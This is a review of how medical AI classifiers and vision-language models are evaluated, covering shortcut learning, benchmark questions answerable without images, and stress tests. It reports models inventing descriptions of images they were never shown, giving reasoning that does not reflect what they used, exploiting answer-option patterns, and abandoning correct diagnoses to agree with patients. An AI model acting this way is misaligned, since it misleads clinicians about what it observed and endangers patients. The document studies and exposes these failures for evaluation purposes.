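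3. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of the remaining pairs in random order and without knowing which version was which. They described any difference they saw in their own words.
4. The team counted how often each difference appeared and whether it went with the benign or the malignant version.

The classifiers relied partly on legitimate signs. In most pairs, one version showed a darker lesion, and the classifiers nearly always rated darker lesions as more likely to be melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception was a classifier called ModelDerm when the team tested it on dermatoscope pictures, which were absent from its training data.

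The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion. Two treated prominent skin grooves as a sign that a lesion was benign. For another classifier, up to 42% of image pairs had a pinker background in one version than in the other. Dermatologists don't use either feature to diagnose melanoma, although grooves might offer a clue to the patient's age or where the lesion is on the body.

The pinkness suggested that lighting or camera settings might affect the classifiers' output. To test this, the team shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope pictures by fixed amounts and ran the classifiers again. A pinker tint made DeepDerm, a copy of a well-known academic classifier, rate lesions as more benign, lowering its output by as much as 0.17. The same tint made Scanoma, one of the apps, rate them as more malignant. Both changes matched predictions based on the dermatologists' descriptions.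 Since only the colours had changed, a patient could get a different answer under different lighting.

This is strong evidence for the effect of colour, but the team could not test most of the other features in the same way. For example, no available technique could add skin grooves to a picture without altering anything else. The generated images also did not separate some possible causes. The versions that the classifiers rated malignant often had darker skin around the lesion, which could mean that the classifiers respond to dim lighting, skin colour or both. The dermatologists could also report only differences that they could see and describe.

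In the audit, Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which version of a picture looked more malignant, but other classifiers diagnosed real lesions more accurately. This counts against using doctors' agreement as a test of quality, because a model can use the features that doctors use and still combine them badly.

### Hiding the part that matters

Evaluators can mask the region of an image where the disease should be visible. If the model still performs well, it must be using something else. Evaluators don't need to guess beforehand what that other cue is.

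Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied this idea to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. They made five versions of each image: the full X-ray, one with the lungs blacked out along their outline, one with a rectangle containing the lungs blacked out, one showing only the lungs, and one showing only the rectangle. They trained a separate set of networks on each version to detect five conditions.

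The 2024 preprint by Sourget and colleagues gives AUCs for detecting fluid around the lungs with networks that had learned from full X-rays.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Lungs hidden along their outline | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs visible | 0.47 |
| Only the rectangle around the lungs visible | 0.91 |

The networks did far better without the lungs than with nothing else. The same was true, to varying degrees, for the other four conditions.

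The lungs did contain useful information, since networks trained and tested on images of the lungs alone had an AUC of at least 0.85 for the same condition. A network trained on full X-rays may have failed on isolated lungs partly because those images differed so much from the ones it was trained on. The team's measurements support this explanation. They compared the network's internal numbers for full and altered images on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.90 when only the lungs were missing and 0.76 when only the lungs remained.

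Some real signs of disease also lie outside the outline, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart between them. The shape of the blacked-out area could also show that a lung looked smaller than usual. The rectangle removes most of this information, so the results for networks trained on X-rays with the rectangle hidden are stronger evidence. Their lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only each patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image must have contained further clues.

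The team asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 of the images. Those without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. This suggests that the networks used features that doctors don't recognise as signs of disease, although one reader and a small sample can't establish how much a specialist could detect.

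The networks trained on images without lungs did poorly on full X-rays from the NIH collection, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63. This would be expected if they relied on cues specific to PadChest, but the change of format may also have lowered their scores, because they had never been given a full X-ray before. Even networks trained on full X-rays did only moderately well on the NIH images, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72.

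A model can also pass a masking test for the wrong reason. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on networks that detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, using 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.58 with the disc hidden, and 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc hidden. The networks appeared to rely on the disc, as they should.

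The team then slightly enlarged the visible area in photographs of eyes with glaucoma and left those of healthy eyes unchanged, which raised the AUC to 1.0. The networks apparently responded to the size of the disc, or possibly to the extra ring of retina around it. Neither is a sign of glaucoma, and disc size varies between populations. A saliency map that marked the disc would still have looked reassuring.

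### Present, used and harmful

Studies of shortcuts often confuse three claims about a piece of information, such as a patient's age. The first is that the model's internal numbers contain the information. The second is that the model uses it, so that changing it would change the diagnosis. The third is that using it causes harm by making the model's decisions worse for some patients. Evidence for one claim isn't enough to establish the next.

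A probe tests only whether the information is present. Evaluators freeze the diagnostic model, collect the internal numbers from one of its last layers and train a simple model to predict the patient's age from them. Suppose a diagnostic model has two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂, and calculates its score as

score = 2 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

If the number h₂ tracks age perfectly, a probe will predict age from it perfectly. But the model gives h₂ no weight, so age has no effect on the diagnosis through h₂.

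Information may also be present simply because it goes with the disease. If patients with fluid around the lungs are older on average, a model that detects the fluid will encode something about age. Cajas and colleagues therefore define their target as

I(E; A | Y) > 0

where E stands for the internal numbers, A for the attribute and Y for the diagnosis. The expression I(E; A | Y) is the amount of information that the numbers carry about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis.

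Their comparison of detection methods included artificial data with known answers. When two groups of simulated patients differed by 0.2 standard deviations in some of the numbers, five of 12 methods reported a difference. When the groups differed by 0.8 or more, eight did. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed all the false alarms, but would also miss the 0.2 difference. On real chest X-rays, the methods gave the same pattern of yes and no answers for age as for race within each model. The researchers treat this as a warning that simple thresholds can hide real distinctions.

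Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a way to get from presence to harm. They varied how strongly a model encoded age and measured whether its errors became more or less evenly distributed between younger and older patients. To do this, they trained networks on two tasks at once, detecting a disease and predicting age, with most of the layers shared. Each training step changed the shared layers according to

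disease gradient + λ × age gradient

A positive λ pushes the layers to encode age more strongly, and a negative λ pushes them to encode it less. The team trained five networks at each of 25 values of λ, for a total of 125 networks for a task.

The study measured how strongly a network encoded age by testing how well a probe could predict age from the network's representation of a chest X-ray. For a network with no special treatment, the probe's average error was 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The study measured unfairness by how steeply the rates of correct flags and false alarms changed with age.

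Age can be a legitimate risk factor, so Brown and colleagues counted a model's use of age as a shortcut only if it made the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. They tested for a correlation between age error and fairness across the 125 networks. If networks with a larger age error, which encode age less, are also fairer, age encoding is probably contributing to the unfairness.

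For fluid around the lungs, they ran the test on the NIH X-rays and on two selections from them, one that exaggerated the age difference between ill and healthy patients and one that removed it.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Exaggerated | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About none | 0.12 (not significant) |

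The test found a strong shortcut when the team had created the conditions for one and none when they had removed those conditions. Among networks that encoded age to a similar degree, with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of life for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on exaggerated data. A probe measures only encoding, so it would have given much the same result for both groups.

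Reducing the encoding about halved the unfairness in the exaggerated data and lowered AUC slightly. In another experiment, on detecting an enlarged heart, unfairness between Black and white patients was greater in networks that encoded race more strongly. Some networks in that experiment were fairer than the original with no loss of AUC, so whatever they had stopped using was not helping the diagnosis.

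The team's last example was a model that recognises skin conditions from photographs. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. These are the usual signs of a shortcut, but varying how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Acne may look different in older people, or the training data may have contained too few of them.

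That conclusion is less secure than the others. The correlation for acne was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-rays, and its p-value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also can't measure how large an effect is, only detect whether it exists. Whatever the cause, the model is still more likely to be wrong about an older patient with acne.

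Brown and colleagues' test requires a record of the attribute for every patient and the means to retrain the model many times, so a hospital can't run it on a product it has bought. But a hospital can usually black out part of an image or shift its colours, resubmit it and see whether the model's answer changes.

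## Medical question benchmarks answered without the image

Researchers have also tested vision-language models, which take text and images and answer in writing, without giving them the images. Leading models kept most of their score on several widely used medical benchmarks.

### How a question can leak its answer

A typical benchmark question has a short text, one or more images and four or five possible answers, one of which is correct. The text may give the patient's age, symptoms and test results, or it may only ask for the diagnosis. The model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

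In one question from the Polish specialist exams for doctors, candidates see a head scan of an injured patient and must find the one false statement out of five about the bleed. Four statements describe a bleed between the skull and the outer lining of the brain, and the fifth describes a bleed from veins beneath that lining. Anyone who knows both conditions can pick the odd one out without the scan. Yet *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of a question that combines an image with medical knowledge.

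Questions can also reveal their answers in other ways. The patient's history may make one diagnosis much more likely than the rest. Exam writers may choose wrong options in predictable ways. Many benchmarks are public, so a model's training data may have included the questions and answers. The history is medical evidence, but patterns in the wrong options and memorised answers are spurious cues.

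### Scores without the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran six stress tests on the leading models of the time. In the first, they removed the images from 743 image-quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and GPT-5's score fell from 80.89% to 67.56%. On 1,141 questions from a similar quiz in the journal JAMA, its score fell only from 86.59% to 82.91%. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks found that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text alone, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can interpret images.

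The team then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Model (tested in 2025) | 743 NEJM questions, with image | Without image | 175 image-dependent questions, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
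| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-5 scored 37.7% on 175 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 45%, so luck doesn't explain the result. In one example, the text asked only for the diagnosis and offered carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the picture, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all correctly chose dermatomyositis.

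GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer without the image. Refusing was the safest response in the table, but it led to the lowest score. When a benchmark gives no credit for refusing, a model that guesses still gets one question in five right on average, so developers who choose by this kind of score favour models that guess.

Pokrywka and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models in 2026. They used 286 five-option questions with images from Polish specialist exams held between 2023 and 2026. They rated 140 of these as image-dominant, meaning that the answer depends mainly on the image.

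| Model (tested in 2026, with reasoning on) | 140 image-dominant questions, without image | With image | Other 146 questions, without image | With image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.3% | 73.6% | 80.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.0% | 52.1% | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36.4% | 47.1% | 68.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38.6% | 45.7% | 67.8% | 64.4% |

Across all 286 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.0% with the images and about 68% without them. Turning on its reasoning mode raised its score on the image-dominant questions by 11 points without the image but only 1.4 points with it. The extra reasoning apparently helped the model more with guessing from the text than with interpreting the image.

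GPT-5.6 Sol still did better than the human candidates. On the 252 image questions for which the team had candidates' answers, the model scored 77.8% and the candidates scored 70.1%. But the model did much better on text-only questions, at 86.7%, while the candidates scored about the same, at 69.8%.

GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right answer to 42.9% of the text-only exam questions when given only the answer options. Memorisation may explain this. The team checked five other models and found little sign that they had memorised questions, but did not check GPT-5.6 Sol.

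### Changing the options and the image

Gu and colleagues used three of their tests to look for the cues behind the guesses, and ran two of those three on the 175 image-dependent questions.

In one test, the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options. Without images, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, which they interpret as reliance on the position of the answers. But the drop amounts to only ten questions and could be random. With images, GPT-5's score rose by eight questions after the same shuffle, which the researchers say may be random variation.

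In another, they replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which had a much larger effect.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without image | GPT-5 with image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The irrelevant options made the question easier with the image, because they didn't match it. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to chance, even though the correct answer was still on the list. Its earlier guesses must therefore have depended on the original set of options. It may have memorised the published sets or learned which option exam writers tend to build the others around.

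The team also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", the honest choice without an image. GPT-5's score without images rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. Removing one plausible option would have about that effect on its own. If GPT-5's wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong options, its score would rise to 0.377 / (1 − 0.156), or about 45%. GPT-5 seems to have treated "Unknown" as another wrong answer, though the prompt required it to reply only with an option.

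In the remaining test, the researchers replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions with pictures they found online that matched one of the wrong options, which made that option correct. They left the text unchanged. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned links between pictures and answers instead of interpreting the picture.

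The result also shows that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would repeat its original answer, so it could be right after a swap only if that answer had been wrong before, which is at most 17% of the time. In the dermatomyositis example, GPT-5 correctly changed its answer when the picture showed endocarditis or lichen planus, but still answered dermatomyositis when it showed porphyria.

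The researchers acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to diagnose. A journal chooses its quiz images carefully, and a model may have memorised some of them. But GPT-4o's score rose from 36.7% to 41.7% after the swap, so the new pictures were not harder for every model.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report that an image is missing. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, skin lesions and number plates, and sent them without any image. Another model, GPT-5, checked each reply for any mention of the missing image or any sign of uncertainty.

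The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. On average, they confidently described details of the missing images in over 60% of their replies, which the researchers call a mirage. Most models did this 90–100% of the time when the researchers added a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence.

GPT-5 wrote a standard radiology report on a chest X-ray that didn't exist and found no abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro, also given no image, diagnosed an acute stroke and named the artery involved. GPT-5 identified a tissue sample as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, though neither was shown a slide.

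The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a skin photo, heart tracing, brain scan, chest X-ray or tissue slide without attaching the image, and repeated each request 200 times. The model named a disease more often than it called the image normal or declined to answer, and some of the diseases, such as heart attack and melanoma, would need urgent action. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which made the model more likely to answer as if it had seen one. But the same could happen in medical software if an upload failed and the program still reported an attachment.

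Models declined to answer more often in the companies' own chat applications than when the researchers accessed them through programming interfaces. Most of these extra refusals disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

### Why written reasoning does not reveal the missing image

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the image descriptions that models wrote in this reasoning with and without an image. Without an image, the models rarely wrote that they were guessing from the text, and usually described an image that would justify their answer.

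The researchers examined the text but did not trace how the models produced it. A plausible explanation is that a model learns from radiology reports which findings accompany which diagnoses. Once it favours a diagnosis of pneumonia, it can describe a cloudy patch in the lower lung as fluently as if an X-ray showed one. The description can look convincing without establishing what the model used, as can a saliency map that highlights the right part of the lung.

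Gu and colleagues found similar problems when they checked models' explanations by hand. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that were not in the image. When a model misread an image at the start, further reasoning often reinforced the mistake. On about 100 questions from two benchmarks, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini.

Ordinary training gives models little reason to behave differently. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain this with the usual training penalty, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. They prove that the best possible model that ignores images has an average penalty only

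I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

higher than the best possible model that uses them. A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H measures how uncertain the answer is, so the difference is the amount that the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose the answer to one type of question is "yes" in 90% of cases, and the image always shows the correct answer. A model that ignores the image and always gives "yes" a probability of 90% has an average penalty of −0.9 × ln(0.9) − 0.1 × ln(0.1), or 0.33. A model that interprets every image perfectly has a penalty of zero. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, the penalty for ignoring the image would be 0.69. The more predictable the answers are, the less training pushes a model to use the image.

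Training data rarely include questions with a missing or wrong image, so models are rarely penalised for answering them. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples by pairing each training question in turn with its own image, a blank image, an image of the same type from another case and an unrelated image. The correct response to the last three was to decline to answer.

They applied the method to ten models in 15 training runs. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of questions with blank or wrong images, compared with 3–18% afterwards. Most of the remaining failures involved an image of the right type from the wrong case, such as another patient's chest X-ray, an error that could also occur in a hospital. The drawback was that the models sometimes declined to answer when the image was valid. Across four runs of one model, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25%, and few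 doctors would keep using a tool that rejected a quarter of their images.

### A text-only model at the top of an X-ray benchmark

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models from 2025 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy.

That percentage includes answers that are right by chance. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, has only yes-or-no questions in the version used. If a model scores 80% with the images, tossing a coin would score about 50%, or 63% of the model's accuracy.

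Their other experiment doesn't have this weakness. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, and left out the X-rays. On the benchmark's held-out test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test beforehand.

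The comparison was uneven, because the small model had been trained on 100,000 similar questions and the radiologists had not. The result shows that the wording of the questions and options is enough to earn the top score, not that the model knows more about X-rays than the radiologists do. An internal test of an X-ray classifier has the same weakness, because the test images carry the same hospital markers as the training images.

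### Removing the leaky questions

One response is to remove the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure for this, B-Clean:

1. Give every model in the comparison the full benchmark without images, and don't mention that the images are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, and also remove whatever it answers correctly.
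4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with images.

The wording of the prompt in the first step affects the scores. Benchmark designers often look for leaky questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When the researchers did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower on all three benchmarks than when they left out the image without comment. A check that asks the model to guess would therefore miss some leaky questions. The researchers suspect that the model works in two different modes, but the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which may also have affected the scores.

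The researchers applied B-Clean, without the optional step, to three benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM covers medical exam questions, and MMMU-Pro covers many academic subjects. The table shows the scores without images, calculated from the researchers' published counts.

| Benchmark and model | Full benchmark, with images | Full benchmark, without images | Cleaned benchmark, with images |
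|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| MMMU-Pro: GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
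| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro came first on every benchmark before and after cleaning. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. These swaps are weak evidence that the original rankings were wrong, because the two models were only about ten questions apart on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM and about five on the cleaned MMMU-Pro. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

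B-Clean removed 74–77% of the questions, but models had answered some of those correctly only by guessing. Suppose every question in a benchmark had five options and models without the image could only guess. If three models guessed independently, at least one would still be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would remove all of those. With more models, it would remove even more.

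The procedure also keeps questions whose text misleads the models, because the models get those wrong without the image. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The researchers warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures of ability, or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the cleaning.

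### Two possible kinds of mirage

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models produce mirages in two ways. With a textual bias, the model answers from the wording alone. With a spurious image, the wording leads the model to form an internal representation of an image that isn't there, and the model answers from that. Removing textual cues from a benchmark would help with the textual bias but might not affect the spurious image.

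The researchers asked two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the same questions with and without images. They labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and as grounded if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. Then they trained probes to predict these labels from the models' internal numbers. Simple probes on the main sequence of layers were up to 75% accurate on matched pairs of rephrased questions, where guessing would give 50%.

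Probes that used the difference between the model's internal numbers with and without the image were up to 98% accurate. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the labels depend on whether the two answers were alike, so a probe that compares the two runs receives much of the information used to define the labels.

The evidence for two kinds of mirage comes from differences between benchmarks. The team measured how much a question's text helps a model:

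log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If these are natural logarithms, the text of an MMMU-Pro question typically multiplied the probability of the correct answer by 3.3, while the text of a VQA-RAD question reduced it by about a third. Yet mirages were also common on VQA-RAD, where the probes detected them most reliably. The researchers infer that something other than textual bias contributed to the mirages on that benchmark.

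The paper calls this split a hypothesis because its experiments did not change the internal numbers to see whether the answers changed. The labels are also uncertain, because a model might report a normal chest both with and without an X-ray and still have used the X-ray properly when it had one.

### When guessing from the text is legitimate

Doctors also draw conclusions before they look at an image. A cough with fever makes pneumonia more likely, and a good doctor uses that information when interpreting the X-ray. Many benchmark questions include a patient history, so a model that scores well above chance without the image may be correctly estimating how common each disease is in such patients. Testing doctors on the same questions without the images would help show whether the model is doing this or using leaks.

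But correct reasoning of this kind can still miss patients whose disease isn't the usual one, and the X-ray matters most for them. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain history have pneumonia and the other 20% have a lung tumour. A model that uses only the history will always answer pneumonia, so it is right 80% of the time and misses every tumour.

Prevalence can't explain all the results either. Many of the 175 image-dependent NEJM questions gave no history, and GPT-5's advantage on them disappeared when the wrong options changed. The 3-billion-parameter model improved by learning the patterns of one benchmark, which wouldn't help with a real patient.

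Gu and colleagues accept that newer models are better at the underlying task. On the 175 questions with images, GPT-4o scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 66.3%. After the image swap, which made memorised answers wrong, they scored 41.7% and 51.7%. The researchers describe the gains under their stricter tests as real but modest. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

### Exam scores and real patients

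Text-only medical exams raise the same question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Alaa and colleagues examined this for MedQA, a benchmark of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. People often treat a high score as evidence of a model's medical knowledge.

The researchers matched each question to ten real patients at a large academic medical centre whose doctors had made the diagnosis or chosen the drug given in the correct answer. They then tested language models on both the questions and the patient cases. The last column gives each model's accuracy on patients matched to questions it had answered correctly.

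| Model (results published in 2025) | MedQA | Real patients | Real patients, if correct on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

If MedQA measured usable medical knowledge well, the figures in the last column would be close to 100%. The models also ranked differently on MedQA than on real patients. Llama 3 was second from last on MedQA and first on real patients. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.06, which is practically zero.

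Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and all of them are now old. GPT-4 often gave no answer for the real records, which lowered its score. Some drop was to be expected because MedQA offers answer options, unlike hospital records. Alaa and colleagues note that diagnosis alone may be a poor basis for matching patients to questions. They also found that diagnostic questions make up a larger share of MedQA than of hospital work, and that MedQA's case descriptions leave out the irrelevant detail common in real records.

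A comparison by Gu and colleagues supports the same conclusion for images. They list scores for both GPT-5 and GPT-4o on five question benchmarks, and GPT-5 did better on all five. But when both models wrote reports on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, GPT-4o's findings agreed slightly better with the radiologists', scoring 0.153 against 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 1. MedVERSA, a specialised medical model, scored 0.273.

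### Stress tests with untidy patient histories

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested whether seven language models could handle the same medical facts when the patient told them differently. Doctors wrote the cases from scratch to avoid memorised answers. Each case had a tidy version and a harder one, with complications such as irrelevant details, emotional language, events out of order or a patient who contradicted the test results.

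Five of the seven models judged urgency correctly in 39 of the 40 tidy cases, which were too easy to distinguish between them. Their scores differed widely on the harder cases.

| Model (tested in 2026) | Information score on harder cases | Correct judgments reversed when the patient contradicted the evidence | Judgments unchanged by patient's age, sex or residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.06 | 10% | 90% |
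| DeepSeek | 4.79 | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.60 | 27% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.95 | 15% | 85% |
| Qwen-Int4 (compressed) | 1.47 | 5% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 27% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B with extra medical training | 0.49 | 50% | 68% |

The information score rises when a model extracts more of the relevant facts and fewer wrong ones, and falls when its answer is longer. The formula in the paper can't produce values as high as 5, so the researchers must have rescaled the scores, and only comparisons between models are meaningful.

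In one case, a patient firmly denied drinking, although blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol. GPT-5 had made the correct diagnosis in the tidy version of the case but dropped it after the denial. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback had made it too agreeable, though they did not test this. The difference between GPT-5 and DeepSeek is uncertain because it is based on small counts, nine reversals against two.

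The compressed model reversed the fewest judgments, so a hospital that chose a model by reversal rate alone would pick it. Its low rate does not show that it is safe, because it also extracted little information from the harder cases, and a model that uses little of what a patient says is less likely to change its answer.

Extra medical training made the 8-billion-parameter model worse on most measures. After the training, the model reversed 14 of its 28 correct judgments when patients contradicted the evidence, and its answers depended more on who the patient was. This is only one example of such training, so other methods or data might not have the same effect.

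All the cases came from doctors at one institution, and a language model graded most of the answers. The researchers compared a sample of its grades with clinicians' grades and found good agreement. They have not yet tested whether a model's results on these cases predict how it performs with real patients.

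## What evidence could support a claim of safety

The evidence a hospital or regulator should ask for depends on what the developer claims. A test set is enough to support the claim that a model ranks stored X-rays well, but much more evidence is needed to show that patients will be no worse off if doctors use the model.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate metric on an internal test | The model is right about most cases from these sources | Which rule it uses and which patients it fails |
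| Comparison with a simple baseline | The image adds something to facts that doctors already have | Whether the addition comes from signs of the disease |
| External test | The score holds at the hospitals tested | Cues shared by all the hospitals, and failures in small groups |
| Slice results | The model works for the listed groups | Groups nobody listed, and the cause of any gap |
| Reliance check | A particular cue does or doesn't change the answer | Cues nobody tested, and how much harm they do |
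| Silent trial | The model works on current patients at the time when doctors would need its answer | How people would respond to the answer |
| Randomised trial | Using the model changes what happens to patients in the trial's setting | Other settings, later versions and rare harms |
| Monitoring in use | The results have lasted | Errors that nobody follows up |

The kinds of evidence in the later rows generally cost more and measure effects on patients more directly, but they don't replace the earlier ones. For example, a randomised trial can show an average benefit but miss harm to a small group that results broken down by subgroup would have revealed.

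A baseline comparison is the easiest addition to an aggregate metric. Ranking patients by hospital alone, for example, gave an AUC of 0.861 in the pooled pneumonia data. An external test is most useful when it shows which kind of error has increased. According to the review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, models lost up to 24% of their specificity on outside data, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests. A hospital adopting such a model should expect more false alarms.

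In a silent trial, the model runs on patients as they arrive, but nobody treating them sees its output. Each prediction has a time stamp, so evaluators can check whether it came before the doctors suspected the disease. This check matters for models such as the Epic sepsis model, which did no better than chance before clinicians had acted. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends that evaluators specify the model's intended use, examine how the inputs and the recorded outcome were produced, and test the model under conditions that match that use.

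### An invented approval decision

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that looks for bleeding in the brain on head scans. Doctors would no longer urgently review scans that the model clears. The hospital approves any model whose sensitivity and specificity are both at least 90%.

The hospital tests the model on 10,000 past scans. Most come from trauma patients, and the rest from people who walked in with a headache.

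| Patients | Scans | Bleeds | Missed by doctors | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 7,900 | 900 | 90 | 27 |
| Walk-in | 2,100 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 110 | 87 |

In each group, the doctors and the model both raise false alarms in 5% of the patients without a bleed, so both have a specificity of 95%. The model's sensitivity is 91.3%, compared with 89% for the doctors. The model passes the rule and performs better than current practice.

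The model finds only 40% of the bleeds in walk-in patients, while doctors find 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the model's rate runs from about 31% to 50%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

A missed bleed also matters more in walk-in patients, because they go home, while trauma patients stay in hospital, where staff are likely to notice if they get worse. Suppose the hospital's doctors agree to count a missed bleed as 1 unit of harm in a trauma patient and 10 units in a walk-in patient.

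| Decision | Harm from missed bleeds |
|---|---|
| Keep current practice | 90 × 1 + 20 × 10 = 290 |
| Use the model for everyone | 27 × 1 + 60 × 10 = 627 |
| Use the model for trauma patients only | 27 × 1 + 20 × 10 = 227 |

Using the model for everyone would reduce the number of missed bleeds but more than double the harm. The exact weights hardly affect this conclusion, because the model does more harm than current practice if a missed bleed is more than about 1.6 times as bad in a walk-in patient as in a trauma patient.

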